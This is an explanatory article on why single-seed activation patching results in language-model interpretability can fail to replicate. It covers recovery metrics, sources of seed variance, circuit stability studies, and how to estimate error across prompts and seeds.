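# Why a single-seed activation patching result can fail to replicate, and what it supports afterwards

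## What a layer patching experiment measures, and what a seed changes

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network matter for a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves part of its internal state, and inserts that state into a run on a different input. If the second run's output moves towards that of the first, the inserted state carried information that the behaviour depends on. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, and researchers mostly apply it to large language models. They also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis.

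A patching experiment involves random sampling of prompts and often of comparison patches, and the model was trained from random initial weights. A seed is a number that fixes such a random choice, so the same code with the same seed makes the same draw. Published effects often rest on one seed, and some shrink with a different one. How much that matters depends on what the experiment measured and which choice the seed controlled.

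### One patch, step by step

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, with one vector of numbers per token position. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, write a layer's output at one position as a sum:

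output = input + attention term + MLP term

The attention term brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP term comes from a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Since the sum includes the input, a layer's output also includes what earlier layers added at that position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

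Layer-level patching replaces one of these outputs. With a standard pair of prompts about landmarks, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", where the right answer is "Paris", and save the output of every layer. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", where the right answer is "Rome", and record the logits. This is the corrupted run. The two landmarks should take up the same number of tokens, so that positions line up.
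3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen layer and one token position overwrite the layer's output with the vector from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.
4. In each of the three runs, subtract the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris". This logit difference is the measurement.

The researcher then repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other layers and for many prompt pairs. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a recent study of ordinary size, covers 160 prompt pairs and all 36 layers of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, with one sweep at the last token only.

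Some results in such a sweep are known in advance. At the last token, the final layer's output alone determines the logits, so patching it restores the clean answer whatever the mechanism is. In the earliest layers, patching the tokens that differ between the two prompts comes close to swapping one prompt for the other, as *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) notes about its own sweep. A layer with a guaranteed effect is no use as a comparison. A large effect in the middle of the stack means that the needed information is present at that position after that layer, though an earlier layer may have put it there.

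### Recovery and its denominator

Raw logit differences are hard to compare between prompts, so most studies rescale them, following a normalisation that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 in the patched run. The patch closes 3.0 of the 6.0 gap between the corrupted and clean runs, so recovery is 0.5. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean logit difference scores 1. Recovery can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots the clean run, or fall below 0 if it pushes the output the wrong way.

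A positive score doesn't always mean that the patch restored anything. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the corrupted model usually puts a high probability on the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model will lower that answer's logit and raise the logit difference. In the example above, a patch that removed the model's preference between the two cities would bring the difference to 0, a recovery of 2.0/6.0 = 0.33. This is a good reason to run controls, which are comparison patches that should have little effect if the claim about the layer is right.

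Recovery scores are also unstable when the denominator, the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences, is small. On a second prompt pair, the model might barely separate the two cities, with a logit difference of 0.3 in the clean run and 0.2 in the corrupted run. A patch that raises the logit difference by 0.3 would score 0.05 on the first pair but 3.0 on this one. Averaging that 3.0 with the earlier 0.5 gives a mean recovery of 1.75, whereas pooling the two pairs before dividing gives 3.3/6.1, or 0.54. One weak pair in a small sample can therefore dominate the mean, and a new draw of prompts may add or remove such a pair.

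Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found this behaviour in real data. They used a related ratio to score how far a circuit (a sub-network that is supposed to carry out a task) departs from the full model's behaviour, with zero as a perfect score. Most prompts built from one sentence template scored low, but one prompt reached 20, and around 80 at some circuit sizes. The extreme scores occurred when the denominator was near zero, and the gap between circuit and model before division tended to be smaller on those prompts than on the others.

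Authors have found several ways round this:

- *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small denominators, which on one task left 229 of 256.
- *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports plain logit differences for a control in which the clean and corrupted values almost coincide.
- *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) counts how often the patched model still ranks the right candidate above the wrong one.

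Dropping pairs limits the result to prompts on which the model has a clear preference. The problem hardly arises when the gap is wide. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) can compute recovery for each example and then average with little risk, because its denominators average 10 to 13 logits.

### The practical guides of 2023 and 2024

Early papers corrupted prompts and scored patches in different ways. Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the first systematic comparison in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They tested two kinds of corruption, adding large random noise to the key tokens and replacing those tokens with similar ones, as in the Colosseum prompt. When they patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was hardly visible with token replacement. Across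 window sizes, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommended replacement where the prompts allow it.

They also preferred logit differences to probabilities. In one of their tasks, the corrupted model gave the right answer a probability of only 0.03, so a component that works against that answer could lower it by 0.03 at most, and measuring probability failed to reveal one known component of this kind. They advised patching single layers before trying windows of several layers, because windows typically gave a peak at least 20 per cent higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

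The 2024 guide by Heimersheim and Nanda separates two directions of patching. Copying clean state into a corrupted run, as in the steps above, tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the clean state. If a behaviour requires components A and B together, restoring A alone doesn't restore it, but corrupting A alone breaks it. Two sound experiments on the same model can therefore give different results for the same component, even without randomness.

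The guide also distinguishes exploratory patching, a sweep that generates hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, which tests an already proposed circuit. It limits every result to the distribution of prompts used to obtain it. The seed matters here because it often determines which prompts the experiment draws from that distribution.

### What a seed can change

"We used three seeds" can mean at least five different things.

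The most common kind of seed controls the prompts. For *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), the patching experiment used 250 prompts chosen at random with seed 42. Another seed would have picked a different 250 for the same model. Sometimes the prompt seed changes only the order of the examples within a prompt. In Liu (2026), *In-Context Fixation*, a study of how example labels in a prompt can override the right answer, each of the 20 seeds in the hold-out test shuffles the same eight examples into a new order. Good results on the held-out seeds therefore show that the effect survives reordering, which is useful but much weaker evidence than surviving new examples. When the corruption is random noise, a seed also fixes the noise.

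A seed can also determine the controls. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) compares every real patch with 32 random patches of the same size, all generated from a fixed seed. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* takes the inserted state from a different item chosen at random, and repeats this 50 times per model. The number of draws matters because a single random control can give an unusual result by chance.

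*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports an atypical control seed in an experiment that removed attention heads, the parallel units inside a layer's attention step. (Removing components is called ablation. It is related to patching, and the control works the same way.) On a copying task, the model Pythia 1B scored 4.05 per cent with nothing removed. Removing a random set of heads should have lowered accuracy or left it about the same, but with the original control seed it rose to 36.05 per cent. Eight further seeds gave a mean of 8.02 per cent, ranging from 0.65 to 28.30, and Xu found no consistent mechanism behind the increase. In OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, the original control was typical, at 0.90 per cent against a mean of 1.12 over the new seeds, but nobody could have told the two cases apart from one seed.

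Reading a logit difference takes one pass through the model and involves no sampling, but some experiments let the patched model write an answer, choosing each token at random according to its probability. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a patch at layer 20 turned a hallucinated answer into a correct one in 33.3 per cent of 24 trials, while sampling again without a patch did so in 10.4 per cent of 48. Because answers can change without a patch, an experimenter has to subtract that baseline rate before crediting the patch. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) avoids the issue by always taking the most probable token, which removes the sampling seed from the experiment.

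Some experiments use a tool that has to be fitted first, such as a set of directions inside the layer's vector that lets the patch replace only part of the state. The fitting may have its own seed. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) reports a reproducibility test over five seeds that keeps the model's saved activations fixed and reruns only the later fitting stages. The paper analyzes representations and involves no patching, but this test design is common. Agreement across those seeds is evidence that the fit is stable, but it doesn't test whether the result holds on new prompts.

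The largest change comes from the training seed, which fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, so a new training seed produces a new model. Xu trained a small model with six different training seeds. All six models learned the same retrieval task, but each used different attention heads. After retraining, whatever layer 7 did in the old model may happen somewhere else in the new one.

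### Rerunning and replicating

If the weights, prompts and inserted states stay the same and the experimenter reads logits without sampling, the clean, corrupted and patched outputs are fixed, and so is recovery. Changing the seed in the configuration file makes no difference if no remaining step draws a random number.

Rounding adds a little noise to patching results. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measured this noise for patches on pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small. When they repeated 24 of their original measurements with the original batching, every one matched exactly. They then ran a larger set of patches in reverse order and in batches of 7 instead of 16. This typically changed their measure, a contrast between four runs, by about 0.00003 logits. The median size of that contrast for the head pairs they studied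 was 0.012 logits, about 400 times larger. Rounding matters only for very small effects, such as those in the control pairs, where fewer than half of the contrasts exceeded ten times their own noise level. It will not change a recovery of 0.42 to 0.21 unless the denominator is tiny.

Rerunning the same code on the same draws checks that the stored result came from the stored code and data. A related check is to patch in a state that should change nothing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* confirms that patching nothing reproduces the unpatched probability exactly, and *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* includes four such dummy patches for every condition, one of which replaces a state with itself. These tests catch software errors, but an effect can pass all of them and still be specific to the 250 prompts drawn.

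Replicating means repeating the experiment with new random draws. Kadu and colleagues also did this, registering their criteria in advance and drawing 24 new prompts, three from each of eight sentence templates they had not used before. They kept the model, heads, controls and analysis the same. This was a replication over prompts, and a fairly demanding one, because the sentences had new wording as well as new names. Wu and colleagues treat drawing more prompts of the same kind and rephrasing them as separate sources of variation. A replication over controls would have kept the 24 old prompts and drawn new comparison patches, and a replication over training would have needed a newly trained GPT-2. A paper could describe any of these as "a different seed", but some test the original claim much more severely than others.

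### Two runs that disagree

In this example, whose numbers are invented, a researcher patches one layer of a language model, the target layer, and claims that it matters for some behaviour. Each run also includes several controls, which patch another layer or take the inserted state from another source. The control mean is their average effect, and the strongest control is the one with the largest effect. A margin is the target layer's effect minus either the control mean or the strongest control's effect. Run B repeats Run A with a new seed.

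| Recovery (invented data) | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Target layer | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Control mean | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Strongest control | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Margin over the control mean | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Margin over the strongest control | 0.12 | −0.03 |

On Run A alone, the claim looks well supported. The target layer recovers three and a half times as much as the average control, and no control matches it. In Run B, the target layer still beats the average control by 0.07, but one control beats the target. Most of the change is in the target layer, which lost half its effect, while the control mean rose by only 0.02 and the strongest control fell by 0.06. We assume that both runs are free of bugs and that each would give the same numbers if rerun.

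Researchers who accept every number in that table can still disagree about how the results affect the claim. On one view, Run A was enough if the claim concerned only one model on the prompts used, because anyone can recompute that effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, agree that the effect is exact for a fixed pair of prompts, but they treat it as one draw from a distribution, so a general claim needs an estimate with a stated error. The argument of Kadu and colleagues leads to a third position, that even two matching runs could fail to rule out rival mechanisms, because patching one place at a time may never reach the states where those mechanisms differ.

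The disagreement is about four questions about the table. Did the researcher pick the target layer because it scored best in Run A, which would inflate that run's result? Does the layer have to beat the average control or the strongest one? Should anyone expect the effect to survive retraining? If Run B counts as a failed replication, which claim has failed?

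## The view that one run suffices for a claim about one model

Suppose the new seed in the invented example drew new prompts. The target layer recovered 0.21 of the gap on Run B's prompts, but it still recovers 0.42 on Run A's. People who defend single runs start from this point to defend an existence claim: in this model, on these prompts, this patch changed the output by this much.

Few researchers argue for the position outright. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) come closest in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of case studies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They call their examples "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, accepts the view conditionally.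 If the aim is to describe one model, which Trott calls "idiographic" research, mapping the circuit in that model may be enough, and whether it generalises is not a concern. Trott thinks that most interpretability researchers want to find general laws, which he calls "nomothetic" research.

Researchers usually leave this view implicit, and readers have to infer it from the decision to study only one model. Most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single point in its training, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues observe in *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how training produces behaviour.

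A single case can refute the claim that a model never does something. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then look up the capital, or it might have memorised the whole association. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the internal features they had labelled as Texas and activated the features for California, found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". (This method is related to patching, but it changes selected directions in the model's state and leaves the rest of a layer's output alone.) The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that this model never uses an intermediate step, and retraining the model wouldn't change that. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried,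 and they call their published cases a biased sample. Those cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often the model reasons this way, but they can still show that it sometimes does.

### How closely the measurement repeats

An existence claim is only useful if other people get the same number. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why they mostly should. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. But on one machine, a language model normally adds them in the same order on every pass. In the article's demonstration, a graphics processor multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times and gets results identical to the last bit. The order can change with the batch size (how many prompts the machine processes together), the hardware or the software version.

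These changes can matter a good deal when a model writes long answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always taking the most probable token. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format.

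This is weaker evidence against calling a patch deterministic than it first appears. Those reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and a near-tie between two words can change everything after it. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the two leading candidates had probabilities of 46.65 and 46.64 per cent. An experiment that reads one logit difference after one pass has no such chain of choices.

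Low precision still shifts the internal states that a patch copies. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) compares last-token states layer by layer with a 32-bit reference run on a different processor. The lowest cosine similarity (1 means two vectors point the same way) was 1.000000 for another 32-bit run and 0.9757 for a BF16 run. So it is fair to call a patch scored on logits "close to deterministic", provided the researcher records the precision, batch size and hardware.

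*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a recovery score as an average over a stated population of intervention tests. Once the researcher has fixed which components to patch, the average is only over prompts. An existence claim fixes the prompts too, so nothing is left to vary except rounding.

### Models with only one trained copy

For most large models, nobody outside the developer could repeat the training. The Pythia models, a public series made for research, are among the best-documented language models, but their original release has only one training run per size. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine runs for each of five sizes but stopped at 410 million parameters because of the computing required. They mention another group that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds, but the intermediate checkpoints are still not public.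 If journals required a second training run for every patching result, they could publish almost none about the models that people actually use.

On its own, this is a weak argument. Trott considers it as an objection to his own position and replies that a question doesn't become less important because it is hard to investigate. A better argument is that someone who audits a deployed model wants to know about those particular weights, since they produce the answers users see. That model is the entire population of interest, and the auditor has examined it. A retrained copy might use different layers, as *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports for a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, but the auditor's finding would still be true of the deployed model.

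Biderman and colleagues draw a similar distinction in data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Some methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and trained again, while others hold the actual training run fixed and estimate how each example affected that particular model. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers often confuse these two questions. By the same reasoning, retraining a patched model tests a different claim from the one the original patch supported.

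They write, however, that answering the narrower question of why a model did X on input Y has "some utility", for example to companies concerned with product assurance or compliance, but is "fundamentally limited" as science. They would rather know why training produced the behaviour. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a study of small networks that learn mathematical group operations, had already found that reverse engineering one network was not enough to understand the behaviour in general. Both criticisms concern the value of an existence claim and give no reason to think that a carefully scoped one is false.

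The practical weakness of this view is that claims about one model go out of date. Trott quotes Chris Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that if circuits mostly differ between models, researchers would have to study "a handful of models of particular societal importance" and hope that these stop changing every year. Such models have kept changing. When a developer replaces a deployed model's weights, the old finding no longer applies to the model in use, and someone has to run the experiment again. Automated tools would make this easier, which helps the case for studying models one at a time.

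### A case where the effect held: in-context fixation

Liu's study of in-context fixation is a good example of what one trained model can support. It mainly used Pythia-1B, which is larger than any Pythia model with extra training runs. Liu gave the model eight labelled examples followed by a test item such as "barks, fetches sticks:". When all eight examples were labelled "cat", the model never preferred "dog" for a dog item. With balanced labels, it did so 56 per cent of the time. Liu calls this failure fixation and used patching to find the layers responsible.

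Liu paired each test prompt with a control prompt, used as the clean run, that had the same test item but balanced labels. The patch copied only the attention term, not the layer's whole output, at the final token in layers 7, 10 and 11 of the model's 16 layers. Because both prompts had the same test item, the patch couldn't carry over an answer to a different question.

| Mean probability of "dog" in Pythia-1B | |
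|---|---|
| All examples labelled "cat" | 0.048 |
| Same prompt, three layers patched | 0.431 |
| Matched prompt with balanced labels | 0.443 |

Liu reports a recovery of 98.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 84.2 to 111.7. The three means in the table give 0.383/0.395, or 97.0 per cent, presumably because Liu averaged the recoveries of single observations rather than taking the ratio of the averages. Small denominators probably didn't distort the result much, because the gap averaged 0.39 and Liu excluded the three observations in which it was below 0.01.

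Each of the 400 observations was one test item under one seed. Observations that share an ordering of the eight examples are not independent, so the effective sample size is below 400. Liu therefore resampled whole seeds when computing the interval, and acknowledges that with 10 to 20 seeds such intervals may be a little too narrow. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, since recovery was positive for 99.7 per cent of items.

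Liu also ran a cross-validation over 20 orderings, in four groups of five. Mean recovery was 102.9 per cent. The highest score, 116.8 per cent, came from a group that overlapped with the orderings Liu had used earlier to compare all 560 possible sets of three layers. The other three groups scored 95.3, 95.3 and 104.1 per cent, and their average of 98.2 is the fairer figure to quote. By either average, the effect persisted after reordering with very little loss.

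A recovery above 100 per cent means that the patched run gave "dog" a higher probability than the matched run did. The model's average probability for "dog" on the matched prompts was only 0.443, which left plenty of room for a higher one after the patch. If the probability for an item is 0.05 before the patch, 0.43 after it and 0.40 on the matched prompt, recovery is 0.38/0.35, or 109 per cent.

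A partial patch can do better than the run it copies from if it restores components that help the right answer and leaves out those that work against it. Heimersheim and Nanda point to attention heads that consistently work against the right answer. Something similar must happen in Pythia-1B whenever patching three layers recovers more than 100 per cent. Patching the attention term at the final token in all 16 layers would reproduce the matched run exactly, because both prompts end in the same token and the examples can affect that position only through attention. Restoring the other 13 layers as well would therefore bring the probability of "dog" back down. Liu found a larger overshoot when patching individual heads. The best four recovered 87.6 per cent and the best eight recovered 129.8 per cent.

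The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The same three layers recovered 113.5 per cent in the search over layer sets. When Liu replaced each item's own matched run with an average over the other items' matched runs, recovery was 108.1 per cent. These figures all support the claim that the patch restores most or all of the lost probability in this model on these prompts, but they don't justify quoting the recovery to a decimal place as a property of Pythia-1B.

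### Where the claim stops

Even if one run suffices for a claim about one model, that claim covers only the prompts used. Liu showed fixation in four tasks, including sentiment and temperature, but the recovery figures for Pythia-1B come from prompts about dogs and cats. We can't infer from them how much the same patch would recover on film reviews, or with eight different examples in the prompt. A confidence interval doesn't help, because it reflects only variation across the orderings Liu sampled.

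The claim also does not cover other models. Liu tested one, Llama-3.2-1B, which has the same number of layers and shows the same failure. Its three strongest layers were 14, 9 and 15, which together recovered 41.9 per cent. Reaching 89.2 per cent took five layers. The finding that layers 7, 10 and 11 cause fixation therefore does not hold for language models in general.

Researchers often exceed these limits in a single sentence. Suppose patching layer 12 restores the right answer on 160 prompt pairs, and the researchers write in their abstract that "layer 12 computes the country of a landmark". "Computes" implies that layer 12 works out the country, but patching would give the same result if layer 9 had worked it out and layer 12 only passed it on. "Computes" also describes what the model does without intervention, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026)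 warns that an intervention can work without matching the model's natural computation.

Writing the claim in the present tense extends it to every landmark and every wording. If the sentence names no model, people will also read "layer 12" as a location that other models share. Biderman and colleagues object to a similar made-up claim, "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects", arguing that it describes an implementation detail rather than a stable phenomenon.

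One run does support a more specific claim: "In this model, copying the output of layer 12 at the last token from the clean run into the corrupted run restored 42 per cent of the logit difference, averaged over these 160 prompt pairs."

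## The view that a patching effect is an estimate with error

A researcher who reports that a patch restored 42 per cent of the logit difference on 160 prompt pairs is usually interested in all prompts of that kind. The 160 pairs are a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different figure. On this view, a patching effect is an estimate, like a poll result, so it needs a margin of error.

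Méloux and colleagues make this case most fully in a variance analysis that they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. For one component of a model, one clean prompt and one corrupted prompt, they define a score as the change in the output when the component takes its corrupted value during the clean run. A general claim is about the average of these scores:

target = mean score over all prompt pairs of the kind under study

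Nobody can run all of those pairs, so researchers average over a finite dataset. The more the score varies between prompts, the further that average may be from the target.

### How much causal scores vary

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the base model and one trained to follow instructions, on three standard tasks. In indirect object identification, the model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In subject-verb agreement, it must choose between a singular and a plural verb, and in Greater-Than, it must complete a range of years with a later year.

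They scored edges, the connections that carry the output of one attention head or MLP to a later one. Exact scoring takes separate passes for every edge and every prompt, so they did it only for GPT-2 small on two of the tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean (a coefficient of variation of roughly 0.5).

A coefficient of variation of 0.5 is manageable, because an average over 100 independent prompts then has a standard error of 5 per cent of its value. If layer effects vary about as much as edge effects, a researcher who patches one layer, chosen in advance, can get a usable average from an ordinary sample. This reasoning does not apply to a layer picked because it scored best.

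The larger problems come from circuit discovery, which ranks thousands of edges and keeps a few. To save computation, most researchers replace exact patching with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges in a few passes. With this method the coefficient of variation was above 1, meaning the standard deviation was larger than the mean. Researchers then apply a cut-off to the scores to select the circuit, so a tiny change in average score can move an edge near the cut-off into or out of it.

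Méloux and colleagues measured the result by running circuit discovery again and again on altered data, with a more accurate variant of the gradient method. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no common edge score 0. They altered the data in three ways:

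- Bootstrap resampling built 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all.
- New datasets came from the same broader distribution as the original.
- Paraphrasing reworded the prompts, except in the agreement task, whose prompts were too simple for it.

| Mean Jaccard index between circuits | Bootstrap | New dataset | Paraphrase |
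|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama base, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama base, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama base, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Llama instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

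The overall averages are 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that authors should call a circuit stable only if it averages above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only one of the eight combinations in the table, GPT-2 small on agreement, meets that standard, and every resample there gave the same circuit.

Oddly, the bootstrap did worst even though it only reuses prompts from the original dataset. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism holds up better when the prompts change. Circuit size may also contribute. When they varied the method's settings for the instruction-trained Llama on the indirect object task, the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges. Two six-edge circuits that differ in a single edge share five of their seven distinct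 edges, which gives an index of 0.71 and fails the proposed standard.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the index counts all edges as equally important and could hide a stable core. Their data on GPT-2 small hint at one. Across 330 circuits found for the Greater-Than task with many different settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared, so the method consistently ruled out more than 98 per cent of them. But only seven edges appeared in over 80 per cent of the circuits. In a plain-language summary for the conference, they conclude that many published circuits deserve more caution than they currently get.

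### How much of the instability comes from the tools

Part of this variation comes from the approximation rather than the model. Wu and colleagues designed a different gradient-based score, drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, and compared the resulting circuits. Their circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as those from the standard method did, and often more.

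A better score didn't remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues found that the sentence templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups, and that circuits from one group shared almost no edges with circuits from the other. Méloux and colleagues measured perfect stability for the same model and task, but they had not paraphrased those prompts. A result can therefore be completely stable under resampling and still depend on the sentence template.

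*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the instability finding with a procedure that combines many randomly altered versions of the discovery problem. Across 40 seeds and 100 classes of images, pairs of circuits had a mean overlap of 0.973 on an index equivalent to the Jaccard index. The seeds control the procedure's 1,000 random draws per run. Averaging over that many draws should make runs agree, and their agreement isn't evidence about new kinds of images or a retrained network.

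The choice of measurement can matter more than any of this. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published implementations. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim about where the behaviour is located, and 7,561 combinations produced a claim. Two of these claims chosen at random disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time. Of the two most common claims, one placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other placed it in the late layers.

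Holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered the disagreement rate by 0.138. Holding fixed the seed, which in this study selected the prompts, lowered it by only 0.0009, and Mahale concludes that random seeds are not the problem. The evidence about the metric is good, but the evidence about the seed is weaker. Even if new prompts changed the claims at random, two analysts who shared a seed but used different settings would still disagree as often as any other pair, so the reduction would still be close to zero. Measuring how much the prompts matter requires changing only the seed and keeping every other setting fixed.

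Some software now does this by default. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery, repeats the search on three resamples of the data and reports the mean Jaccard index. Three resamples give only three pairs to compare, which is far fewer than Méloux and colleagues recommend but more than a single run provides.

### Comparing a result with an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that apparently responded to human emotions, because nobody had corrected for the thousands of comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard, argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Its equivalent of the salmon is a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so any explanation of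 how it performs a task must be an artefact.

The paper lists many methods that yield plausible explanations for random networks, including circuit discovery on toy models. Its demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random weights and 300 film reviews. Several directions in the model's internal state correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal states, also predicted the sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon, but the probe would still succeed because random layers pass on information that was already in the words.

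The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on a set of alternative networks that lack the supposed mechanism, and to count how often they do as well as the real one. With B alternative networks:

p = (1 + number of alternatives that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

Twenty alternatives are enough for a p-value of 0.048, and 100 can give 0.0099. The paper tried this with 100 random networks per experiment:

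- For sentiment in BERT, the probe beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers did.
- For the location of places in a small Pythia model, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the rest. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in coordinates. The trained model's last layers were still clearly better than the randomised ones.

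All three experiments used probes. Full randomisation is less useful for patching. Patching the final layer at the last token guarantees a recovery of 1, even in an untrained transformer. An untrained model also hardly distinguishes Paris from Rome, so the denominator of the recovery score would be close to zero at every layer.

Another alternative on the paper's list, randomising the weights of one block and keeping the others, suits patching better. Suppose a researcher claims that layer 12 works out which country a landmark is in. If the model still does the task with layer 12's weights randomised, and patching that layer's output still recovers 0.42, then the layer was only passing on what earlier layers had computed. Testing against this explicit alternative hypothesis reveals the problem, which a generic test against zero effect would not detect.

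The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. It also calls the comparison with random networks a low bar, and variation between seeds is only one of the four kinds of failure it distinguishes. The test doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the model were trained with different seeds, because even with a hundred random networks it includes only one trained network.

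### Why more prompts cannot replace more seeds

Some seeds shift every result in a run together. Liu's study of in-context fixation is an example, because one seed fixed the order of the labelled examples for all the test items in a run. In such a case, the effect measured for prompt *i* in the run with seed *s* has three parts:

effect(s, i) = overall mean + shift(s) + deviation(s, i)

The shift is the same for every prompt in the run, and its variance across seeds is the seed variance. The deviation is specific to the prompt, and its variance is the prompt variance. Averaging over n prompts divides the prompt variance by n, but it leaves the shift untouched, because all n prompts share it. Averaging over S independent runs then divides both parts by S. This gives:

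variance of the mean = seed variance / S + prompt variance / (S × n)

The standard error is the square root of that variance. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 between seeds and 0.50 between prompts, so the variances are 0.01 and 0.25.

| Design | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 seed, 100 prompts | 0.0100 + 0.0025 | 0.112 |
| 1 seed, 10,000 prompts | 0.0100 + 0.000025 | 0.100 |
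| 5 seeds, 20 prompts each | 0.0020 + 0.0025 | 0.067 |
| 5 seeds, 100 prompts each | 0.0020 + 0.0005 | 0.050 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts reduces the error by about 10 per cent, while spreading the original 100 prompts over five seeds reduces it by 40 per cent with no additional patches.

A confidence interval computed over the prompts of a single run omits the variation between seeds. With 100 prompts, the researcher would calculate a standard error of 0.50/√100 = 0.050, less than half the true standard error of 0.112. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent interval contains the overall mean only about 62 per cent of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the calculated error falls to 0.005 and the interval contains the mean only about 8 per cent of the time, because adding prompts narrows the interval without moving its centre much closer to the mean.

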